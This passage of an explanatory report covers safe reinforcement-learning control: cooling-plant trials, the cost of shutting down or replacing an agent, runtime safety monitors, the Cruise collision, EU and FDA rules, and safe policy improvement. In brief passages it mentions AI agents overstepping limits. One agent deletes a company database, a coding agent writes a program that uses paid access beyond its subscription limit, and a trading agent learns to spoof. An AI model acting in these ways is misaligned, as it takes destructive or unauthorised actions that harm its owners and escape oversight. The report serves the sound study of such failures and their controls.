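| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

No method combined high success with low cost and little forgetting. Safe EWC and PPO-Lag had low forgetting, but this means little because both seldom completed the tasks in the first place. The exact ranking by cost is uncertain because costs varied greatly between runs, with PPO's standard deviation more than twice its average.

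The arm also showed signs of forgetting the safety constraint. CPO's cost rose sharply when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug was the same, and rose again when the button task returned later in the sequence. Safe EWC avoided these spikes, perhaps partly because its arm rarely reached the button and so had fewer chances to tip the mug. The forgetting scores in the tables would not show such spikes, because they measure reward or success rather than cost.

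An earlier study, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), compared CPO, PPO with EWC, and Safe EWC on the two running robots. When the undamaged HalfCheetah returned, CPO had lost 47% of its earlier reward, PPO with EWC 26% and Safe EWC 20%. Their costs were 787, 25,044 and 680, respectively. EWC helped less when the back leg was missing, and all three methods lost between 62% and 72% of their earlier reward. On Ant, the two EWC methods often did better when they returned to a task than when they left it, partly because they had not mastered it the first time.

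The penalty's effect depends on how it enters training. In the 2026 study, Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the penalty to the loss function instead of subtracting it from the reward. They suggest that it was then too weak, but every reported figure was identical to that for PPO with EWC, which suggests that it had no effect.

All of these tests took place in simulation, and the agents knew when the task changed. The constraints were soft, so a violation added cost without ending the run. The 2026 comparison covered only methods that learn from the current policy's experience. The changes were deliberately severe. In 2025 the team had found that a single policy could handle milder ones, such as a different mass or friction. Adapting to a chiller that slowly collects dirt may therefore be easier than adapting to a robot that loses a leg.

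### Live cooling trials

Reinforcement learning controllers have also run real plants. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes DeepThermal, a system used in four large coal-fired power stations in China. It reports that DeepThermal significantly improved combustion efficiency, but efficiency does not measure how often a plant exceeded its limits.

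The review also includes the cooling of Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count that system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, several of them from Google or its laboratory DeepMind, say that their own reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. The dispute may be partly about definitions, since their agent predicts the results of many actions and picks the best, much as a conventional predictive controller does.

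Their two live trials did include a constraint record. One was on a university campus and the other was in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each lasted three months, with the agent and Trane's conventional controller running the plant on alternate days. In hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, the agent used about 9% less energy than the controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

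The action limits had to hold without exception, and the agent considered only settings that met them. The managers tolerated a small amount of violation of the sensor limits. The published record, which covers one of the two trials, shows that the agent met the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. The energy analysis left out the first two hours after each change of controller. If the constraint record left them out too, it would miss any violations that the handover caused during those hours.

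The agent had considerable help. Every five minutes it assessed about 100,000 possible settings and discarded those that failed this test for any sensor limit:

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted peak reading, $\sigma$ is the disagreement among several models, $\alpha$ sets the safety margin, and $u$ is the limit. With a limit of 45°F and $\alpha=1$, a prediction of 44°F passes if the disagreement is 0.8°F but fails if it is 1.5°F. The building's control system then checked the chosen action and could change it or take back control of the plant. Engineers added hand-written rules to reduce violations further, and the models retrained every day on the latest data.

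The trials show that a learned controller inside such a system can save energy for three months while keeping to its limits about as well as a good conventional controller. How often the policy would have broken those limits on its own is still unknown, and Luo and colleagues did not have time to measure the effect of each precaution. Neither trial covered a full year, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was close to its capacity.

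Other work on data centres also suggests that the safeguards matter. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that first imitated existing control decisions and then corrected the agent's proposed actions before they took effect. It had far fewer temperature violations than an agent whose reward included a penalty, and still saved substantial power. The comparison does not separate the benefit of the corrections from that of the imitation.

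## What does shutting an agent down cost, and can it make things worse?

The cost and danger of shutting an agent down depend largely on what takes over. In Luo and colleagues' cooling trials, the conventional controller already ran each plant every other day, so if the agent had started to break limits, the managers could simply have stopped giving the plant back to it. Few operators have a substitute in such regular use.

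### The case for shutting down

Shutdown ends the agent's violations as soon as it takes effect, whereas retraining or repair may take weeks. An operator can also stop the agent without knowing whether the cause is a wrong simulator, a missing hazard or a worn chiller, each of which needs a different remedy. Shutdown normally does not rely on the model that has just failed, because the conventional controller that takes over has its own track record. A new policy might come from the same simulator in which the old one passed its tests.

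But a shutdown has to happen fast enough to limit the damage. Nobody could have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Knight Capital's faulty router ran for 45 minutes. Assuming it lost money at a constant rate, halting it after five minutes would have avoided about 90% of the loss.

The operator also has to stop everything the agent has started. The coding agent that reached its subscription limit wrote a separate program that used paid access, and such a program can keep running after the agent is shut down. If it did, the operator would also have to cancel the credentials it uses.

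### What a shutdown costs

The expected net cost of turning an agent off for $D$ days is

$$D\,(b+f-v)+s$$

Here $b$ is the agent's daily benefit over the fallback controller, $f$ is the expected daily loss from the fallback's own failures, and $v$ is the expected daily loss from the agent's violations. The last term, $s$, is the expected loss from handing control to the fallback and back to the agent. If the result is negative, the shutdown saves money.

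The invented cooling agent saves $2,000 a day, and each of its violations costs $25,000 on average, including its share of a possible $4 million outage. Now suppose the fallback controller, which we have so far treated as faultless, causes an outage on one day in 50,000. This adds an average cost of $80 a day. Suppose also that each handover has a one in 4,000 chance of causing an outage, which makes $s$ equal to $2,000.

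| How often the agent violates its limit | One-day shutdown | Ten-day shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 50, as before | Costs $3,580 | Costs $17,800 |
| One day in 10 | Costs $1,580 | Saves $2,200 |
| Every day | Saves $20,920 | Saves $227,200 |

Right after a violation, the owner may not know which row applies. A one-day shutdown pays for itself on average if there is at least a 15% chance that the agent has begun to violate its limit daily, assuming it is otherwise working normally. So an owner can reasonably stop an agent that is probably fine, because a day without it costs about $4,000 at most and a day with a faulty one could cost far more. This argument weakens as the shutdown goes on, since the owner should be learning which row applies.

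The fallback controller can also violate constraints, which is easy to overlook. In the cooling trial with a published constraint record, turning the agent off would have lost the energy savings without clearly reducing violations, because the conventional controller was no better at staying within the sensor limits.

Handing control to a fallback is risky because the agent may have left the system in a state the fallback would not usually reach on its own. For example, a conventional controller that normally keeps a server room at 25°C may respond badly if it takes over at 26.9°C with the fans already slowed.

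If the fallback is a human procedure, its quality also depends on practice. An operator who last ran the plant by hand two years ago will probably be slower and make more mistakes when they have to do it in an emergency. Knight's staff, for example, made their problem worse while trying to fix it. Handing the invented plant to its operators for practice one day a month would cost about $43,000 a year, or about 8% of the agent's expected net gain, if they ran it as well as the fallback controller.

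### Is there a safe state to return to?

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without causing further harm while the agent is off. For the cooling plant, that usually means conventional control, which keeps the pumps and fans running after the agent stops. Cutting power to the whole plant would also stop the agent, but the servers would overheat.

An agent driving a car can't be shut down safely until the car has stopped somewhere suitable. A trading firm that halts its agent still owns the shares the agent bought, and their value keeps changing. If an agent is adjusting a sedative during an operation, stopping the drip could wake the patient, and holding the last dose could also be wrong, so a clinician has to take over at once. In these cases, shutting the agent down has its own consequences, and somebody has to plan for them before the agent goes into service.

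Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, planned several kinds of stop, with simpler ones for cars that could do less. An investigation report released by Cruise (2024) lists five levels of malfunction. At the mildest level, the car can finish its shift. At the second, it completes its trip and returns for repair, and at the third it pulls over. At the fourth, a secondary system slows the car while steering it out of places such as junctions. At the fifth, the primary driving system has failed completely and the car stops in its lane.

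### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise had hired to find the cause, concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

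The car then made her situation worse. Its laser sensors had a clear view of only her raised leg, and the software wrongly recorded a collision with the side of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software chose to move to the outermost lane, which was meant to take the car out of traffic and into what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after hitting her, then moved off again almost immediately and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

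The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the position. A fault monitor finally stopped the car because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

This was an automated vehicle, not a pure reinforcement learning agent. It combined a deep-learning model that predicted how other road users would move with a separate planning system, and a collision-detection system selected the response. The accident is still relevant to learned controllers because it shows that shutdown can depend on the part that has just failed. The manoeuvre was safe only if the software had the pedestrian's location, and it had lost track of her.

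A rule to stay put after every collision would also be risky, since a car stopped in fast traffic may be hit from behind. But pulling over requires much more information than staying still. When the record of a collision is unreliable, a car that has already stopped should probably stay there.

Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the flaw. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven a little over five million miles by then, so at that rate it should have expected 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions. Developers therefore need to test safe stops deliberately, including with a person lying in front of the car.

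The accident also led to a shutdown of the whole fleet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless cars across the country. It later stopped supervised and manual driving of its automated vehicles as well. By 2 November it had a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary. But the lawyers who investigated for Cruise blamed the suspension on the company's failure to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, a failure that a software update could not fix. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had ceased operations. This doesn't prove that the shutdown ended the business, but an owner who plans only for the time needed to repair the software may badly underestimate how long a shutdown will last.

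### Handing over only when danger is predicted

A full shutdown gives up the agent's benefits even in the many situations it handles well. In a partial shutdown, a monitor checks the agent's actions and, only when it predicts danger, hands control to a fallback controller. One common version is the Simplex architecture.

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a strict form of this for robots. At each time step, the monitor calculates every place that the robot and each obstacle could occupy while the robot makes the next small part of the policy's intended movement and then brakes to a stop. If none of the robot's possible positions overlap with an obstacle's, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it performs the braking manoeuvre that the monitor approved one step earlier. Because the robot starts at rest, it always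 has an approved way to stop.

The guarantee applies only if a stopped robot is safe and the monitor has adequate information about the obstacles. In one simulated task, a button could become forbidden while the robot was touching it, so standing still could break a rule that the monitor did not cover. In the simulated navigation tests, the monitor received the exact position of every obstacle, whereas the Cruise software did not have the pedestrian's exact position.

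Thumm and colleagues mention that frequent switching causes abrupt braking, high forces on the robot's joints and delays in restarting after a stop. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, add that the safety controller is usually more cautious than the learned policy and performs worse, so each handover to it tends to lower performance.

The monitor also needs the most computing time when danger is close. In Zhou and colleagues' design, the monitor first simulates the policy several steps ahead. If it predicts a violation, it searches for a safe way to continue after the proposed action. If it finds none, it searches again for a different action. If the simulation takes 20 milliseconds and each search takes 50, a routine check takes 20 milliseconds, but finding a replacement action takes 120, which is too slow for a robot that must act every 100 milliseconds.

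Penalizing the agent for each intervention might reduce them, but the penalty is hard to set. On one navigation task, Thumm and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent put avoiding interventions ahead of the task.

They had more success changing risky actions earlier. Their method checks the policy's whole intended action, not just its first small part. If the action might later trigger an emergency stop, the method substitutes another before the robot starts to move. One version tries random actions until it finds one that passes, and the other looks for a safe movement close to the original.

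In a simulated task, a robot arm had to reach a target while a person moved nearby. With the monitor alone, emergency stops occurred in 2.5% of steps, or about ten times in a full 400-step episode. Substituting a safe action, either chosen at random or close to the original, reduced this to about 0.25%, or once per episode. Random substitution did not reduce performance, and staying close to the original action reduced it only slightly. Random substitution worked less well in the navigation tasks because it often found no safe alternative.

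These results make partial shutdown more attractive, but the policy being monitored may still be unsafe. An owner should therefore record every intervention, and can use those records to repair the policy.

### When the emergency procedure is too cautious

An emergency procedure can prevent every violation and still do the job badly. Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides*, compared two ways for an agent to use an overly cautious one. With a strict handover, the procedure took full control in dangerous regions. In the alternative, the agent could adjust the procedure's action within a fixed range:

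$$a=a_g+\beta\,\xi,\qquad -\Phi\le\xi\le\Phi$$

The procedure's action is $a_g$, and $\xi$ is the learned adjustment, which can't exceed $\Phi$ in either direction. The factor $\beta$ starts at 0 and rises towards 1 during training, so the agent follows the procedure exactly at first.

The table shows reward over all of training, averaged over five runs. A score of 1 would mean the agent earned the best reward seen in the experiments from the start.

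| Simulated task | No emergency procedure | Strict handover | Adjustable handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Point-Circle | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Point-Reach | −0.29 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of handover kept the agent safe throughout learning when $\Phi$ was small enough, and the adjustable kind scored higher on all three tasks. The difference is least certain on Point-Circle, where the adjustable handover's scores had a standard deviation of 0.19. Strict handover still did much better than no procedure, which suggests that even a clumsy fallback can be worth having while an agent learns.

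If $\Phi$ is too large in the adjustable version, the agent can override the caution that made the procedure safe, and an owner can't find the right value by trying larger ones on a real plant until something breaks. Daoudi and colleagues also gave the agent a reliable indication of where the procedure should apply, which they acknowledge may be a strong assumption in more complex systems. For an agent that has just violated a hard constraint, the strict handover is the safer choice, even though it earns less.

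### Legal duties to stop

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, intervene or halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must come to a halt in a safe state, so cutting the power may not be enough.

Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act to take corrective action immediately. The provider can make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, so the Act does not always require a shutdown. Article 26 is stricter for the organisation using the system, which must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines.

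None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were generally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to delay them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for high-risk AI built into products under certain EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028.

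Investment firms that trade by algorithm already have a more specific duty under EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which requires them to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately (known as kill functionality). The US rule that Knight broke instead requires controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. Blocking the orders would have prevented most of Knight's loss. Cancelling unexecuted orders partway through would have stopped Knight's positions from growing, but it would still have had to close the ones it already held.

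## What does replacing the model cost?

An operator who stops an agent still needs something to run the plant for the coming months, and can restore an earlier version of the policy, train a new one from scratch, or switch permanently to a conventional controller that does not learn. An earlier version is quick to restore but may have the same fault or no longer fit the plant. A new policy takes the longest to prepare and has never run the plant. A conventional controller is familiar, but the owner gives up the gain that justified using a learning agent.

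### Returning to an earlier version

Engineers call this a *rollback*. It works best when the violations began with an update, such as when continued training has made a policy break a limit it used to stay within. Luo and colleagues' cooling models retrained every day, so yesterday's version would suit the plant almost as well as today's but would probably share its fault. A version from last summer is less likely to have a recent fault, but the plant may have changed since then. If the fault is in the original cost function, every earlier version has it.

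Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of algorithms that use fallible predictions, that a rollback must convert the system's state and handle the costs it has already incurred. They describe the state problem in caches, which are small, fast stores of data. A learned rule and a conventional rule may keep different items in the cache, so switching between them can itself cause delays while the contents change. A restored cooling policy can likewise start with a room warmer than it would have allowed.

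Violations before a replacement still count when a budget covers a whole day. Suppose the cooling plant may exceed its temperature limit for 25 minutes a day, and the agent has used 19 of them by noon, when the operator replaces it with an earlier version. The earlier version acts as if it had the full budget and uses another 10 minutes in the afternoon. The plant therefore exceeds its limit for 29 minutes that day, although each version used fewer than 25.

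A hurried rollback can also spread a fault, as it did at Knight Capital.

### Returning to conventional control

Permanently returning to conventional control costs the same per day as a shutdown, but the cost continues for as long as the plant runs. In the invented cooling example, an agent that violates its limit on one day in 50 is worth $1,580 a day more than the conventional controller, or about $577,000 a year. The owner would recover part of that by no longer paying people to retrain and monitor the agent.

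Zhao and colleagues also note that, in graph algorithms, discarding a prediction and running a classical method is safe only if the analysis includes decisions that nobody can undo. The same applies to replacing an agent. If a building's owner bought a smaller chiller because the agent needed less capacity, the old controller may no longer be able to keep the building cool.

### Training a new policy

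The computing cost of training a new policy ranges from trivial to very high. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* that repeating the training of AlphaStar, an agent that played the video game StarCraft at grandmaster level, would cost several million dollars. An industrial controller usually needs far less computing, but its owner also has to pay for data, engineers' time and tests. If the agent has to learn on the real plant, it will also violate constraints during training.

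The new policy may have faults that nobody has seen. Zhao and colleagues describe *shadow execution*, in which a new model receives live data but does not control anything. This can show how quickly the model responds and what it proposes, but not, by itself, how the plant would behave under the new policy, because the old controller still determines the temperatures that both receive.

Replacing a policy can also invalidate the system's guarantees. According to Zhao and colleagues, a proof remains valid after a change of model only if it covers every possible output or the new model satisfies all the proof's assumptions. The robot monitor of Thumm and colleagues checks every movement the policy proposes, so its guarantee does not depend on which policy is running. But a filter trained on the old policy's logs may be inaccurate in situations that arise only under the new policy.

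The figures in this comparison are invented. The cooling agent has begun to violate its limit on one day in 10, which makes it worth $420 a day less than the conventional controller. An earlier version violates the limit on one day in 50 but saves only $1,700 a day in energy because the plant has changed. A new policy should save $2,000 a day with the same violation rate, but it costs $150,000 and takes 90 days to train and test. Each handover has an expected cost of $1,000.

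| Plan for the first year | Net gain over conventional control |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller all year | −$1,000 |
| Conventional controller for 90 days, then the new policy | $282,500 |
| Earlier version for 90 days, then the new policy | $397,700 |
| Earlier version all year | $466,200 |

If the new policy works as intended, it earns $300 a day more than the earlier version and recovers its extra cost after about 500 days in service. If it violates its limit more than about once in 31 days, it earns less than the earlier version and never recovers that cost. A short trial may not reveal this problem, because a policy that violates its limit on one day in 20 has a 21% chance of completing 30 days without a violation.

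The ranking depends heavily on how well the earlier version still fits. If its violation rate were one day in 14, it would be slightly worse than conventional control, and the new policy would look much more attractive.

### Reusing the old policy and its data

A new model doesn't have to start with no knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues studied ways to pass on what an old agent has learned, which they call *reincarnating* reinforcement learning. The simplest is fine-tuning, which continues to train the old network and so normally keeps its structure. They also developed QDagger, which can transfer a policy to a different kind of network. The new agent first trains on stored data from the old one. It then gathers its own experience while minimising

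$$L=L_{\text{reward}}+w_t\,D(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_{\text{new}})$$

$L_{\text{reward}}$ measures errors in the agent's estimates of future reward. $D$ is larger when the new policy gives less probability to the actions that the old one prefers. The weight $w_t$ falls to zero during training, so the new policy imitates the old one at first and can later improve on it.

In one test, Agarwal and colleagues trained new agents on ten Atari games for 10 million frames (screen images), after the old agent had trained for 400 million. Agents trained with QDagger scored higher than the old agent in 75% of runs. Agents trained with several older methods performed much worse once the old policy stopped guiding them. The table gives results from their other experiments.

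| Task | Training from scratch | Reusing earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, same network | 400 million frames, about a week | 20 million more frames, a few hours |
| Atari, larger network | 100 million frames | 50 million frames for nearly the same score |
| Simulated humanoid running | 10 to 12 more hours to catch up | Faster at first, similar final score |
| Simulated balloon navigation | No new agent matched the old policy | One matched it and another surpassed it |

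These savings don't count the training of the old agent, which is reasonable for an owner who already has one. They also vary between tests. In the humanoid test, fine-tuning the old agent eventually made its performance worse. In the balloon test, the old policy had trained for 40 days, while each new agent trained for 10 to 12 hours. Fine-tuning the old policy worked better than either transfer, probably because its original training covered a wider region. Each balloon result averages only two training runs.

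Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) observe in *XQCfD* that earlier methods rapidly "unlearn" a strong starting policy, and they designed a network to prevent this. Their method achieved the best results to date on several sets of simulated manipulation tasks. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports that data from earlier experiments sped up learning on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. When the original training data were unavailable, the researchers first ran the starting policy unchanged to collect new data, which took only 20 trials on the arm and five on the four-legged robot. This step made learning more stable on the four-legged robot and the car, but the arm learned well without it.

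The main concern for an owner with an unsafe agent is that the new policy may inherit the fault. Agarwal and colleagues warn that reuse can carry over undesirable traits. If the old policy slows the fans too much on hot afternoons, for example, the second term in QDagger's formula trains the new policy to do the same. Later training may correct this, but only if the reward or cost function penalises it. The transfer experiments in the table measured task performance, so they do not show whether the new agents violated fewer constraints.

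Reusing the data is probably safer than copying the policy. The owner can recalculate the cost of every stored step with a corrected cost function, which turns the old agent's violations into examples of what to avoid. This works only if the logs include the relevant quantity. If nobody measured the pressure in a pipe, the owner can't apply a new pressure limit to the old data.

### When replacement is the better choice

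An agent trained on the wrong objective may need replacing because its ordinary behaviour depends on the error. Removing the spoofing from Byrd's trading agent, for example, would remove much of what its policy had learned to do. A new agent with the same reward and permitted actions would probably learn to spoof again, so the owner has to correct the reward, the cost function or the permitted actions before training one.

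Sometimes the policy cannot represent safe behaviour. If the safe fan speed depends on whether a valve is open and the policy doesn't receive the valve's state, further training can at best find a cautious compromise. The owner has to add a sensor input and perhaps change the network. QDagger allows such changes, so replacing the network doesn't necessarily mean discarding everything the old agent learned.

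A fault may also affect so many situations that correcting them one at a time takes too long. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes repair as a way to avoid costly retraining. The procedure searches for starting states that lead to violations, changes the policy to remove those violations, and searches again. Boetius and Leue acknowledge that the loop may never end, and they report no experiments. An owner who tries repair should therefore decide in advance how much time and money to spend on it before switching to a new policy.

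Repeatedly changing a model can leave it worse than a newly trained one. The best evidence comes from OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes ten months of training with about twenty major "surgeries", which let the developers change the game or the network without restarting training. They then trained a second agent from scratch with the final design. This took two months and about 20% of the original computing, and the second agent won more than 98% of its games against the first.

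This result supports replacement only after the design has settled. The developers needed fewer resources to train the second agent because they had learned which design to use while training the first. If they had restarted after each surgery, at two months each time, the project would have taken 40 months, though they call this comparison naive because they would have made fewer changes if each one required a restart. The experiment compared only two agents and measured their skill at a game, not their safety. It still suggests that a heavily modified policy can stop improving at a level that a newly trained one surpasses.

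Patches outside the network, such as the hand-written rules around Luo and colleagues' cooling agent, can also accumulate. Twenty such rules, each active or inactive at a given moment, have more than a million possible combinations. Many will never occur, but if nobody knows which ones matter, a new policy that needs fewer rules may be easier to test.

### Rules on changing a model

Replacing the model can require a new regulatory assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act must undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*, even if the same organisation continues to use it. For most categories of stand-alone high-risk system, the provider does this assessment itself, which is less of an obstacle than an outside inspection.

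According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system should count as new if its intended purpose changes or if another change, such as a different operating system or software architecture, may affect its compliance. Changes to a system that continues to learn in service are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the first assessment. A provider could therefore plan for a cooling policy to adapt to dirty chillers within stated limits. Using the policy for a different purpose would require a new assessment.

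Neither passage mentions rollback. If the earlier version passed an assessment and the rest of the system is unchanged, there is little reason to treat that version as new, but this is an interpretation.

These rules are also changing even before the high-risk requirements apply. The Commission warns that the Digital Omnibus amended Article 43 and that the Commission's page does not yet include the new wording. The Omnibus moved machinery, including industrial robots, to a separate regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an independent guide to the amendment, explains that the Commission must add equivalent high-risk requirements to the EU's machinery regulation.

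The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its marketing application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach that complies with the law.

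The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance includes an example of ventilator-settings software, which is fairly close to a learned controller. A plan for such a product might allow its maker to retrain the model on data from more hospitals, as long as each new version passes specified tests. To add a sensor input that the plan did not mention, the maker would have to decide under the FDA's ordinary rules whether the change needed a new submission.

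Both systems favour changes that the developer anticipated. This is sensible for routine retraining, but it can encourage a manufacturer to keep adjusting a policy that it ought to replace. The quickest lawful response to an unexpected violation may also be to stop using the model. A provider that needs a new architecture may have to rely on a conventional controller until the new version passes its assessment.

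## How can an update be shown to be no worse than the policy in service?

An owner who keeps a policy can still update it, provided each new version passes a test before taking control. *Safe policy improvement* means releasing a new version only when data show, at a stated confidence, that it is no worse than the policy in service. The data normally come from the policy in service, so the owner can reject a bad version without ever deploying it. Unlike shadow execution, this test also estimates what would happen if the new version took control.

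### The procedure

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, set out a procedure that later work often builds on. For an agent with a separate cost, it has five steps:

1. Run the policy in service and record every state, action, reward and cost, along with the probability that the policy gave to each action it took.
2. Train a candidate policy on about a fifth of the episodes and keep the rest for testing.
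3. Estimate the candidate's reward and cost from the test episodes, with a margin for error.
4. Release the candidate if even the pessimistic end of each estimate is at least as good as the policy in service.
5. Otherwise change nothing.

Thomas and colleagues tested one score per episode, so an owner who tracks cost separately from reward needs a second test of the same kind for cost.

The split in step 2 prevents the common error of testing several candidates on the same data and releasing whichever passes. If two candidates each have a 5% chance of being wrongly approved, the chance of a mistake can reach 10%. Training may compare thousands of policies, so the owner should evaluate only one of them on the test data.

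Step 3 has to estimate how one policy would perform from episodes that another policy produced. It does this by *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to episodes that the candidate would produce more often:

$$\hat\rho=R(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

$R(\tau)$ is the total score of episode $\tau$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The product is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how likely the two policies were to take the recorded actions. Suppose the policy in service slows the fans on 20% of hot afternoons, and the candidate would do so on 40%. An afternoon with slowed fans counts twice, and any other afternoon counts 0.75 times. If servers overheat on 10% of the afternoons with slowed fans and on no others, they overheat on 2% of hot afternoons under the policy in service, and the estimate for the candidate is 4%.

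The owner chooses a minimum performance $\rho_-$, usually that of the policy in service, and an error rate $\delta$, such as 5%. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\text{the procedure releases a policy whose true performance is below }\rho_-\big)\le\delta$$

Even if the test gives each worse policy at most a 5% chance of passing, most of the policies it releases can be worse than the one in service. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are slightly worse and 10 are better. The test may pass four or five of the worse ones. If there are only enough data to confirm two of the better ones, most of the released policies will be worse.

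Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on a small grid world, an advertising task built from a large company's data, and Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. With their strictest error bound, the procedure needed 900 episodes to approve an improvement on Mountain Car, or 400 with extra precautions against overfitting. With a bootstrap, which estimates the margin by resampling the data, it could approve improvements after as few as 50 episodes. The allowed error rate was 5%, but the procedure wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of the Mountain Car trials and in none of the others. The bootstrap's guarantee is only approximate, and the tasks measured reward rather than safety.

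### Why cost is harder to test than reward

The logs contain no episodes with actions that the old policy never took. Thomas and colleagues note that if the candidate would take such actions, importance sampling underestimates its score. This error is cautious when the score measures reward, but dangerous when it measures cost. Suppose the candidate would sometimes switch off a pump that the old policy always left running. No logged episode shows the overheating that follows, so the estimated cost is too low.

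Logs without any violations create a similar problem. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero, so every candidate is estimated to cause no violations, even one that would overheat the plant daily. Bootstrapping would give a margin of error of zero, because no resample would contain a violation.

The owner can reduce both problems by scaling the cost $C$ to between 0 and 1 and testing $1-C$ as if it were a reward. Missing episodes then count against the candidate, and the margin reflects how much the likelihood ratios vary even when the logs record no cost.

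If a policy never or hardly ever varies its actions, its logs contain little or no evidence about other actions, and no formula can make up for that. Luo and colleagues' logs, in which the settings hardly varied, have this problem. An owner may have to add some randomness to the policy in service before it can be improved this way, which carries its own risk.

### Why updates have to be small

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin of error that holds for any independent observations between 0 and a maximum $b$:

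$$m=b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a cost between 0 and 1, the one-sided 95% margin with $n = 1{,}000$ episodes is about 0.039. If the average cost in those episodes is 0.10, the owner can be 95% confident that the true average is below 0.139.

That calculation applies if the candidate itself ran the episodes. With importance sampling, each cost is multiplied by a likelihood ratio. If the ratio can reach 10, so can the weighted cost, and the margin grows to about 0.39. The number of episodes needed to restore the original margin grows with the square of the largest ratio:

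| Largest likelihood ratio | Margin with 1,000 episodes | Episodes for a margin of 0.039 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 10 million |

A single cooling plant running one episode a day would take 274 years to collect 100,000 episodes, while a hundred similar plants could collect them in less than three years.

The ratio for an episode is a product over all its steps, so small differences compound. A cooling agent that acts once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day. A candidate that changes every decision can raise the probability of an action by only about 0.16% each time if the day's ratio is to stay below 10 in the worst case. But if it changes just three decisions a day, it can double the probability of an action each time and the ratio will not exceed 8. An owner will therefore find it much easier to test a correction for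 hot afternoons than a policy that behaves slightly differently all day.

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible spread of costs. The strict bound that Thomas and colleagues use relies on the observed spread and cuts off extreme weights, so it usually needs fewer episodes. But *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) warns that importance sampling gives highly variable estimates and fails when episodes are long.

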